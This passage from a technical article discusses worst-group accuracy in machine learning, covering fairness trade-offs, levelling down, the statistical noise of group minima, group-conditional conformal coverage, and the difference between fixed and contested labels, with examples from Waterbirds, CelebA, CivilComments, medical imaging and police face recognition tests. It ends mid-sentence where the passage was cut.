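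## What does worst-group accuracy cost, and what does it leave out?

Raising worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists results for Waterbirds. Ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% and an average of 97.3%, group DRO has 90.6% and 92.7%, and refitting the last layer on balanced training data has 90.2% and 97.0%. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of these averages, so the other three groups together lose about 5 points of accuracy with group DRO and about 0.6 with refitting.

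### When does one group's gain cost another?

Some errors can be reduced in one group only by adding errors in another. Suppose a tenth of the Waterbirds photographs were too blurred to show which kind of bird they contained. The training set would then have about 350 blurred landbirds on land and 6 blurred waterbirds on land, and no classifier could tell them apart. A classifier could only vary how often it labeled a blurred bird on land "waterbird". Using that label half the time instead of never would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5 points, lower it on landbirds on land by 5 points, and lower average accuracy by 3.6 points.

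Other errors occur because the network has learned too little about a group. For example, a clear photograph of a duck in a forest contains enough information to classify the bird, so if the network gets it wrong, better features could correct the mistake without lowering accuracy on any other group.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, separate these sources of error. They divide a group's expected error into noise N (uncertainty in the labels themselves), bias B (what this kind of model cannot fit) and variance V (what depends on the particular training examples). The gap between groups 1 and 2 is

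$$\left|(N_1+B_1+V_1)-(N_2+B_2+V_2)\right|$$

A simple model with high bias has to distribute its mistakes among the groups, so helping one tends to hurt another. Zietlow and colleagues argue that in a deep network, which fits its training data almost perfectly, nearly all of the gap comes from variance. More varied training data can reduce variance for everyone. (They count noise as zero because most image datasets record one label per picture. Mistakes on blurred photographs would therefore count as variance, though more data would not remove them.)

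They tested this on CelebA by generating extra training images, each a blend of real photographs with the same label. They added these images either for every group or for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. The table gives average accuracy and then the lowest group accuracy, both averaged over 32 prediction tasks.

| Groups | Training images | Ordinary training | Extra images for everyone | Extra images for the worst group |
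|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10,000 | 89.4% / 85.7% | 89.6% / 85.9% | 89.6% / 85.9% |
| Sex and label | 10,000 | 85.7% / 62.2% | 85.2% / 63.5% | 84.9% / 64.4% |
| Sex and label | 160,000 | 87.4% / 61.7% | 87.3% / 61.8% | 85.8% / 68.1% |

With groups defined by sex alone, worst-group and average accuracy both rose slightly. With groups defined by sex and label, and the full training set, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points while average accuracy fell by 1.6. When the label helps define the groups, improving accuracy on one group can more directly reduce it on another. A classifier can do better on blond men by predicting "blond" more often for all men, but it will then mislabel more men who are not blond. The same change can also reduce precision, as Yang and colleagues found.

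### Minimax and equal error rates

Maximising worst-group accuracy gives a minimax classifier, whose highest group error is as low as possible. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative lowers one group's error without raising another's. A minimax classifier may not be Pareto-efficient, because several classifiers can have the same highest error but different errors on the other groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) looks for a minimax classifier that is also Pareto-efficient.

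A classifier with equal accuracy on every group can be worse for all of them than one with a higher minimum accuracy, as the imaginary Waterbirds classifiers in the first section showed. More generally, if a classifier has the same error r on every group, the minimax classifier, which minimizes the highest group error, has an error of at most r on every group. No group therefore gains accuracy from the equal classifier, provided that the groups agree on which answers are correct.

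In practice, training a model to have equal error across groups can make every group worse off. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) compares this goal with minimizing the worst group's error (minimax) on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with groups defined by race and by gender. The minimax model's error was about 32.5% on the worst group and as low as 29.5% on others, while the model trained for equal errors had an error of 38% to 39% on every group.

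*Minimax Pareto Fairness* points out that a developer who insists on equal error rates could do better by starting with the minimax model and raising the error of the better-served groups. On COMPAS, reversing a random 7% of predictions for the group with a 29.5% error would raise its error to 32.5% without benefiting anyone in the other groups.

### Levelling down in practice

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this kind of levelling down, in which a fairness method closes a gap by making groups worse off. It proposes requiring a minimum rate for every group. The most common fairness measures set no such minimum. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) in each group. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, yet a classifier that answers at random satisfies both measures.

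Zietlow and colleagues tested a range of existing fairness methods on CelebA, and all of them lowered accuracy for both men and women. These methods included oversampling, a form of balancing, which greatly raised worst-group accuracy in other experiments on the same dataset. The results probably differ because the experiments used different groups. The other experiments grouped images by both sex and hair colour, which are strongly correlated. Zietlow and colleagues grouped by sex alone and averaged over 13 labels that earlier work had classed as independent of gender, so balancing had little correlation to remove.

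Levelling down also occurs outside deep networks. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found it in logistic regression models that predicted outcomes such as income and employment from US census surveys. When one method set a separate decision threshold for each group to satisfy equalised odds, accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst group defined by race and sex together. Balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, fell by 5.7 points in the whole population and 3.2 in the worst group. Equalised odds requires the same true and false positive rates in every group, so no group can have better rates than the model can achieve for the group that is hardest to predict.

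However, an auditor might never recommend that method, because only 1.7% of the cases where it narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point also kept accuracy within one point of ordinary training.

Levelling down can also reduce access to opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta built under a legal settlement to make ads reach different groups more evenly. The system reduced the measured differences between groups but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as housing. The settlement did not require Meta to keep the total number of views the same.

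*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result after testing eight fairness methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting credit risk. The methods helped disadvantaged groups at the expense of privileged ones. Depending on the method, the true positive rate of disadvantaged groups rose by a large amount in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, while that of privileged groups fell by a large amount in 25.0% to 62.5%. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because changing the decision threshold can give one group more favourable decisions and another fewer while lowering accuracy for both.

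They then applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged groups. These groups kept their gains, the privileged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as with the method applied to everyone. The share of people receiving the favourable prediction rose by only 0.01 on average. This approach would not help a lender with a fixed number of loans, because each extra loan to one group would mean one fewer for another.

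### In defence of equal rates

Several defences of equal error rates do not depend on levelling down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable harm to predictions for others. Making the advantaged group's predictions worse would not answer that complaint. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about the groups. Hellman also treats such a difference as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself. On these views, a gap is a reason to investigate, and reversing predictions at random to close it would only hide the evidence.

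Hedden argues that fairness requires only calibration, which means that a risk score of 70% should correspond to a 70% chance of reoffending in every group. If groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups, so accepting Hedden's view means tolerating unequal errors. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

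A stronger defence is that equality matters in itself. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer*, a paper on health policy, argues that levelling down can express a commitment to people's equal moral worth, and that this sometimes matters more than improving some people's welfare. The argument could support equalising error rates even when no group's predictions improve. But its defenders would have to justify additional wrong diagnoses, or more people being wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend.

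### How noisy is the minimum?

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n examples from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy on a group is 85%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.8 percentage points with 56 examples. It is 3.1 points for the 133 images in the smallest Waterbirds validation group and 2.7 points for the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set. Reducing it to one point would take 1,275 examples.

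Taking the minimum biases worst-group accuracy downward, because the lowest of several noisy readings is usually one that chance has pushed down. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) calculate in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* that the lowest of four independent, normally distributed readings with the same true value is on average 1.03 standard errors below that value. Four groups of 56 examples each, all with a true accuracy of 85%, will therefore have an average measured worst-group accuracy of about 80%.

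This bias can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose another model has a true accuracy of 81% on one group and 95% on the other three. The weak group nearly always has the lowest measured accuracy, so the measured minimum averages about 81%. This model will look slightly better than the one with 85% on every group, though its true worst-group accuracy is 4 points lower.

Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the models share many of their mistakes. Suppose that, out of 56 images, only the first model is right on five and only the second is right on two. The first model leads by 5.4 points, but the standard error is 4.7 points, so the lead is too uncertain to show which model is better. With separate test sets of 56 images each, the standard error would be 6.7 points. Repeating the training with new random seeds measures how much results vary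 between training runs, but does not correct for a small or unusual test group.

The worst group can also change between training runs. Tomar compared runs of ordinary training that differed only in their seeds, which also changed the sampled data. In the reference set, the worst group defined by race and sex changed in 58.4% of the comparisons. Researchers who identify the worst group from a single run may therefore name the wrong one.

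### Averaging the three worst groups

These problems grow with the number of groups. If a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of 144 groups, and each group has 56 examples, the lowest measured group accuracy is expected to be about 72%. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, redrew pictures in different artistic styles to create datasets with up to 144 groups, each combining one subject with one style. On difficult datasets, worst-group accuracy approached zero as the number of groups grew, even for models with fairly high average accuracy. This made it hard to search automatically for good settings, because many different settings produced nearly the same score.

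They propose choosing settings by the average accuracy of the M worst groups:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{Acc}_{(j)},\qquad \text{Acc}_{(1)}\le\text{Acc}_{(2)}\le\cdots$$

In the example with four equal groups of 56, the average of the three lowest is about 83.4%, much closer to the true 85% than the minimum is. Mussard and colleagues tested M = 3 on a dataset of textures, training with subsampling and running each configuration 50 times. With at least four subjects and four styles, choosing settings by this average gave higher worst-group accuracy on test data than choosing them by the minimum. With eight subjects and eight styles, even choosing by ordinary accuracy did slightly better than choosing by the minimum.

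They still report the minimum as the final result, which is sensible because an average can hide a low score. Groups with accuracies of 40%, 90% and 90% have the same average as three groups at 73.3%, and a hospital would want to know that the model is only 40% accurate for one group.

### Finer and overlapping groups

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of men and women from each of two races. A model is 95% accurate on women of the first race and men of the second, but 75% accurate on everyone else. Its accuracy is 85% for each race and each sex, so grouping by race or sex alone would hide the 75%.

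Groups can also overlap. A comment in the CivilComments dataset may mention several of the eight identities and so count towards several groups. A model can be accurate on comments that mention women and on comments that mention Muslims, but inaccurate on comments that mention both. Group DRO's guarantee covers mixtures of the defined groups, and the comments that mention both are not necessarily such a mixture.

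Making every combination of identities its own group removes the overlap, but eight identities give 256 combinations, many of them with few comments or none. Tomar excludes any group with fewer than 25 test examples, which avoids publishing unreliable figures but leaves the smallest groups unmeasured. Finer groups therefore expose more failures only if someone collects enough data to test them.

### Changes inside a group

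A model can also fail when the members of a group change between training and testing. Jo and colleagues created such changes in three datasets. In one, the blond men had no glasses in training but wore them in testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated the test images of one rare group by 90 degrees.

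Their remedy extends group DRO's uncertainty set. Besides changing the mixture of groups, it lets each example's internal features z(x) move a short distance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\ell(\theta;(z',y))\right],\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

As with the size adjustment in group DRO, smaller groups get a larger allowance, here because their training examples are less likely to be representative. At each step, the algorithm moves one example's features, then makes the usual group DRO update with the resulting loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the usual data, then on the changed data.

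| Method | CelebA | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% / 59.8% | 73.1% / 65.9% | 90.6% / 91.7% |
| Last-layer retraining on training data | 80.7% / 50.3% | 59.8% / 28.0% | 90.2% / 89.2% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4% / 72.1% | 73.6% / 71.8% | 90.8% / 93.7% |

On the usual data, group DRO and the new method differ by about a point or less. On blond men with glasses they differ by 12.3 points, although the new method also loses 18 points there. The standard test set would not reveal this difference. Jo and colleagues chose these changes themselves, and small movements in feature space may not cover changes that occur elsewhere.

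In the Waterbirds column, group DRO unexpectedly does better after the change than before it. Jo and colleagues trace this to the dataset's known labelling errors, which affect three species. With corrected labels, worst-group accuracy on the usual data rises from 90.6% to 94.1% for group DRO and from 90.8% to 95.1% for the new method. Accuracy then drops on the changed data, as expected. Group DRO's 3.5-point increase from correcting the labels is larger than many of the differences between published methods, so small gains on the original labels may partly reflect how well a model reproduces the errors.

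### Can users trust the model's confidence?

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top answer is correct. Some applications instead need a prediction set, a list of labels that should include the correct one at a stated rate, such as 90%. For a bird that is hard to classify, the set might contain both "waterbird" and "landbird". The share of cases in which the set includes the correct label is called coverage.

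Conformal prediction, a standard way to build such sets, scores every possible label, with higher scores for labels that fit the model's output less well. The simplest score is one minus the label's probability. The developer scores the correct labels in held-out calibration data and finds the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below that threshold.

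The 90% applies to all cases together. In one experiment by Octadion and colleagues, prediction sets from an ordinarily trained classifier covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration data, so the threshold depended almost entirely on the other groups. With 91% coverage in those groups and 51% in this one, overall coverage would still be 90%.

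Octadion and colleagues express the shortfall exactly. Let π be the worst group's share of the calibration data, t the shared threshold, and F the fraction of correct labels with scores at or below t. Then

$$0.90-F_{\text{worst}}(t)=(1-\pi)\left[F_{\text{rest}}(t)-F_{\text{worst}}(t)\right]\le(1-\pi)\,D_{KS}$$

D_KS, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest difference between the two F values at any threshold. If scores in the worst group have the same distribution as scores in the rest of the data, both the distance and the shortfall are zero. The result assumes that scores vary continuously, that the threshold gives exactly 90% coverage on the calibration distribution, and that calibration and test examples within each group come from the same distribution. On Waterbirds, the measured shortfalls were 59% to 93% of the bound, and on CelebA they were 43% to 58%.

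The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. A new image's group depends partly on its label, which is unknown, so the method tests each possible label in turn. For a bird on land, it compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. Under the same assumption about examples within groups, each group's expected coverage is at least 90%, however the developer trained the model.

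Octadion and colleagues compared ordinary training with four methods designed to help the worst group, including last-layer retraining and a last-layer version of group DRO. All of them used frozen features from pretrained networks. The table gives worst-group coverage for ordinary training and the difference between the best and worst training methods.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, shared threshold | Ordinary training, group thresholds | Spread across methods, shared | Spread across methods, group |
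|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 points | 0.3 points |

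Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap under every training method. Worst-group coverage still fell short of 90%, again mainly because the minimum of several noisy estimates is biased downward. Mean coverage over the groups was 90.2%, and worst-group coverage on Waterbirds was 86.6%, close to the 87.0% that a perfectly valid procedure produced in simulation.

The same pattern held when a whole network was retrained. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8%. With a shared threshold, worst-group coverage rose from 56.8% to 73.3%, but with a separate threshold for each group, it was about 86% with or without group DRO. A developer can therefore correct coverage by setting thresholds for each group, without making the model more accurate.

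Group thresholds require the true or predicted attribute for each new image. In 30 of 34 cases, worst-group coverage with predicted attributes was within two points of coverage with true ones, but Octadion and colleagues warn against inferring sensitive traits to make decisions about individuals. The coverage guarantee also fails if the mix of images within a group changes, as with the blond men wearing glasses. Octadion and colleagues tested only changes in the proportions of the groups.

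Better coverage can also come from less informative answers. In the CLIP experiment on Waterbirds, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. With only two possible labels, a set containing both is always correct but gives the user no information. Training methods aimed at the worst group still seemed useful, since the best of them gave that group smaller sets than ordinary training in five of six settings, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people used prediction sets to make decisions. Equalising coverage produced the largest difference in outcomes between groups of any rule tested, because it widened the difference in set sizes.

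## When is there a right answer that no preference can change?

Worst-group accuracy counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the recorded label, so it means little unless the label is the right answer. When two groups of people label the same input differently, the label is fixed if a fact or an agreed rule settles it, so that at least one group must be mistaken. The label is contested if both groups could know all the relevant facts and still disagree.

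### Birds, faces and tissue

A bird's species is a fixed label. If some people call a bird a gull and others call it a crow, at least one group is wrong. The label "waterbird" also depends on the rule Sagawa and colleagues used to decide which species to include. A kingfisher lives near water but counts as a landbird in their dataset. Someone who preferred another rule would be asking a different question, but each photograph would still have one right answer.

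Face matching also has a fixed right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, face recognition errors had contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant.

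A tissue slide either contains a tumour or it doesn't. Pathologists may disagree about a difficult slide, but they disagree about what the tissue is, and further tests could show who is right. The tumour classifier in the first section lost accuracy at a new hospital because it misclassified a larger share of slides, not because the pathologists there wanted different answers.

### The formal difference

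Suppose the input x settles the label, so that there is a function f* with y = f*(x) for every example in every group. Then f* has no errors in any group:

$$\text{Err}_g(f^*) = 0 \ \text{ for every } g$$

In principle, a model's accuracy on one group can improve without falling on any other. Trade-offs between groups arise only because data and model capacity are limited. A developer who can afford 1,000 more labelled photographs has to divide them among the groups, and a small network may lack the capacity to learn to classify every group accurately.

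Now suppose that groups A and B judge the same inputs but give different labels, y_A(x) and y_B(x), to a fraction δ of them. A model that does not know whose judgement it should predict gives one answer per input, which can match at most one group where they differ. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

$$\text{Err}_A(f)+\text{Err}_B(f)\ \ge\ P\big(y_A(x)\neq y_B(x)\big)=\delta$$

At least one group has an error rate of δ/2 or more, however much data the developer collects. The table shows the best results for three aims when the groups disagree on 20% of inputs and group A supplies 90% of the labels.

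| Aim | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Lowest worst-group error | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest error when told whose judgement to predict | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Waterbirds, a model lowers its worst-group error by learning more about birds. Here, groups A and B have opposed judgements, so the model lowers it by matching A on half of the disagreements and B on the other half, which is only one of many possible compromises.

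### When the input leaves room for doubt

A label can be fixed even when the input does not reveal it. Identical twins are two different people, but a photograph of one may not show which twin it is. Grother (2026) puts the share of Americans who are identical twins at 0.7% in *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US standards institute NIST.

If groups are defined only by an attribute, this kind of uncertainty doesn't necessarily force a trade-off between their accuracies. If a faint shadow on an X-ray means illness 30% of the time for both men and women, "healthy" is the more accurate guess for both. If it meant illness 30% of the time for men and 60% for women, no single answer would be best for both, but the developer could solve the problem by giving the model the patient's sex.

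When the label helps define the groups, doubt about the label does create a conflict between them, as with the blurred birds in the previous section. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The X-rays of 60 ill and 740 healthy patients show clearly whether the patient is ill. The other 200 X-rays look alike, and 40 of them come from ill patients. The groups are the ill and the healthy, and the only choice is how many of the 200 ambiguous X-rays to classify as "ill".

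| Unclear X-rays called "ill" | Accuracy on the ill | Accuracy on the healthy | Missed illnesses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 69%, chosen at random | 88% | 88% | 12 | 111 |
| All | 100% | 82% | 0 | 160 |

Ordinary training favours the first row, which has the fewest errors in total. Minimax training favours the second, which finds 28 more ill patients but raises 111 more false alarms, about four for each extra case.

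Whether that exchange is good depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should call every unclear X-ray "ill", but if it is only twice as bad, the hospital should call none of them "ill". The minimax objective doesn't account for how harmful each error is, so it can select the middle row in either case.

### Error rates in face matching

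Face matching has fixed labels, and public bodies have measured its errors by group. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of software that police use to search the Police National Database. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with stored custody photographs and gives each a similarity score. Users can set a threshold so that a search returns only faces that score above it.

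The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, a search also returns faces when the person is not in the database, and all of those are false matches.

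The table gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the share that returned a false match for a person who was not.

| Group | Found, threshold 0.9 | Found, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
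| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The group with the worst result depends on the threshold and on which type of error matters more. At a threshold of 0.8, the software finds nearly everyone, but one search in ten for a Black woman outside the database returns a false match. At 0.9, the false matches disappear, but the software misses 17% of Black men.

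Some of these differences could be due to chance. The seven-point gap between Black women and Black men at 0.9 narrowly missed statistical significance, but the gap in their false matches at 0.8 was highly significant. One of the laboratory's criteria for an equitable system is that the differences between groups are not significant. A test with fewer volunteers would find fewer significant differences, so it could pass a system that a larger test would fail.

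Grother reports much larger gaps for an algorithm from 2023 that decides whether two photographs show the same person. At a single threshold, it wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Searching a database multiplies the risk. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with false match rate FMR, the chance of at least one false match is

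$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

Suppose an operator searches for a person who is not on a watchlist of 100 people, all from that person's group. At these rates, the chance of a false match is 0.6% for the young Polish man and 75% for the older Nigerian woman. The operator would normally raise the threshold for such a search, and would then miss more true matches. Some search algorithms don't follow this formula, so their error rates need separate tests.

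Missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, for example when the lighting is too dim for dark skin or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches also occur with excellent photographs, because an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. NIST names scarce training data for a group as one possible reason.

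If that explanation is right, better training should help, as the formal argument implies for a fixed label. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This fits the explanation, though it does not show what data those algorithms were trained on.

Error rates measured on one system are a poor guide to another's. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* describes how Essex Police chose a threshold of at least 0.6 to equalise false matches across groups. A campaign group pointed out that this figure came from a test of a different company's algorithm. Similarity scores have no common scale, so a threshold that is fair for one algorithm may not be fair for another. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that Essex actually uses, the software found 89% of the people it should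 have, with a false match rate of 0.017%.

### Diagnoses recorded with errors

A diagnosis is usually a fixed label. If one doctor says a patient has pneumonia and another says the patient doesn't, one of them is wrong. Sometimes the answer depends on a rule as well as a fact. Radiologists commonly call a heart enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest on an X-ray. A medical body could change that threshold, but patients' wishes don't affect it.

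The recorded label is less reliable than the diagnosis. For large collections such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care, rather than from a new reading of every image. A label can be wrong because the radiologist missed something, the report left it out, or the software misread the report. By contrast, in one dataset in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a model predicts from clinical notes whether a patient died, which hospitals record far more reliably.

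Group sizes can also be very unequal in these datasets. In CheXpert, the smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images and the largest has 51,606. Refitting the model's last layer greatly raised worst-group accuracy there without changing the labels, so part of the problem came from the model. But wrong labels can also create or hide gaps in measured accuracy.

Suppose the labels are wrong for 2% of patients in one group and 10% in another. A perfect classifier would appear to be 98% accurate on the first group and 90% on the second. But if radiologists overlook the same faint signs in a tenth of the second group, a model may learn to overlook them too. It would then score 100% on that group while being wrong about a tenth of it.

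Noisy labels also distort group DRO. Even a model that has learned everything it can from the images will have an average loss of at least 0.33 on a group with 10% random label errors, compared with 0.10 on a group with 2%. Group DRO will keep giving more weight to the noisier group, where the model has nothing left to learn. Extra weight cannot correct wrong labels, so a hospital has to check a sample of labels from each group against better evidence, such as a CT scan or a panel of specialists.

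### Who decides that a comment is toxic?

Robustness benchmarks treat each comment in CivilComments as having one correct label, like each image in Waterbirds. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced the dataset, which contains 1.8 million comments. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity using the guidelines of Perspective API, a public tool for detecting toxic text. They also marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of the comments.

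*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) explains that a comment's toxicity score is the share of its raters who called it toxic. At least ten people rated each comment, and more than 100 rated some of them. The identity scores are also shares of raters, so both the labels and the groups in this benchmark come from votes. Robustness studies usually turn the toxicity score into a yes-or-no label, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic.

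This step treats a comment that five of ten raters found toxic the same as one that all ten found toxic. It also makes the labels of divisive comments partly random. If 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a random panel of ten has a 37% chance of including at least five who would. With 100 raters, the chance that at least half would call it toxic falls to about 3%.

More raters make the vote more stable, but they do not show that the majority is right. Suppose that 10% of one group and 70% of another would call a certain comment toxic. On average, 22% of the votes will be for "toxic" if the second group makes up a fifth of the panel, 40% if it makes up half, and 58% if it makes up four fifths. The comment's label therefore depends on who was asked, even with an unlimited number of raters.

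In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested whether real groups of raters differ on these comments. They recruited three separate pools of Americans aged 18 to 35, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. All three rated the same comments for toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity. Many of the comments mentioned these identities.

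Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they judged comments related to identity, but a significant difference can still be small. The selection process may also have reduced it. Candidates had to agree with prepared answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, and the recruiting company then chose those who agreed most. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two identities out of the screening, but the screening could still have excluded people with unusual views of toxicity in general.

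Toxicity labels vary with raters' beliefs as well as their identity. Raters with more conservative or more racist views tend to be less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

Using experts as raters does not obviously settle which labels are right. Goyal and colleagues describe earlier work in which feminist and antiracist activists labelled content as racist or sexist less often than amateurs did. But they also cite a classifier trained on experts' labels that flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in White-aligned language.

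Some disagreements about toxicity come from mistakes. An outsider may take a word for a slur without knowing that a community uses it affectionately, or may miss a coded insult that its targets recognise at once. These raters might change their answer if someone explained the word. Whether a comment threatens violence is often a question of fact too. Other disagreements would remain after any explanation, because people differ about how much rudeness is acceptable in an argument. Toxicity is therefore partly contested, and a single label does not show whether raters disagreed because someone was mistaken or because their standards differed.

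A developer can replace the contested question of whether a comment is toxic with a factual one, such as what share of LGBTQ Americans would call it toxic. That question has a right answer, which a survey could estimate. But the developer still has to decide which group to ask about, and what share of that group must call a comment toxic to justify removing it.

Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is easy to misread because the groups depend on the identities mentioned in a comment, not on who rated it. An accuracy of 70% on non-toxic comments that mention Black people means the model agrees with the majority of crowd workers on 70% of them. A model could score 100% in every group and still disagree with most Black readers wherever they differ from that majority.

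Part of the benchmark is still a fair test of robustness. If a model marks a harmless sentence as toxic because it contains the word "Muslim", hardly any rater would agree, and the error is much like labelling a duck by its background. Reporting results separately for comments on which nearly all raters agreed would show how well a method corrects such errors.

### Choices that the facts leave open

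Even when every label is fixed, someone has to choose the groups. The National Physical Laboratory reported results for three ethnic groups because these are the largest in the population and in arrest records. It gave no separate figures for its 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. Broad groups can also hide differences within them. At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

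An evaluator can also compare groups by their error rates or by their shares of all the errors. When the laboratory weighted searches equally across the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the false matches that ranked first at a threshold of 0.7, and white men made up 4%. When it reweighted the same software's searches to match the people whom police arrest, the shares became 9% and 29%, because police arrest far more white men than Black women. The error rates matter if the concern is the risk in each search, and the totals matter if it is how many people come under suspicion.

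Maximising the lowest accuracy is also a choice, because someone has to decide what counts as accurate. NIST has explained that a missed match when unlocking a phone is usually a minor nuisance, because the owner can try again. A false match in a database search can put an innocent person on a list for further scrutiny. In a police search, a missed match may also let an offender go free.

British police have had to weigh these errors against each other. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The police and their critics could agree on every match in the test data and still disagree about how many false leads to accept for each true one, or whether police should use such searches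 at all.

The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the test stresses that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match. It also announces that the Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. The human check reduces the harm from false matches, but Grother warns that people are much worse than current software at comparing strangers' faces, especially when untrained or tired.

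The most consequential choice may be what the model predicts. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, the physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer discusses a widely used algorithm that underestimated the health needs of Black patients. Health systems used it to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues had traced the problem to the algorithm's target. It predicted the cost of a patient's care and treated that as a measure of need, but Black patients often received less care than equally ill white patients, so their care cost less.

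Suppose that a patient's cost is their need multiplied by r_g, which reflects how readily group g gets care. If a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above T, a patient must have

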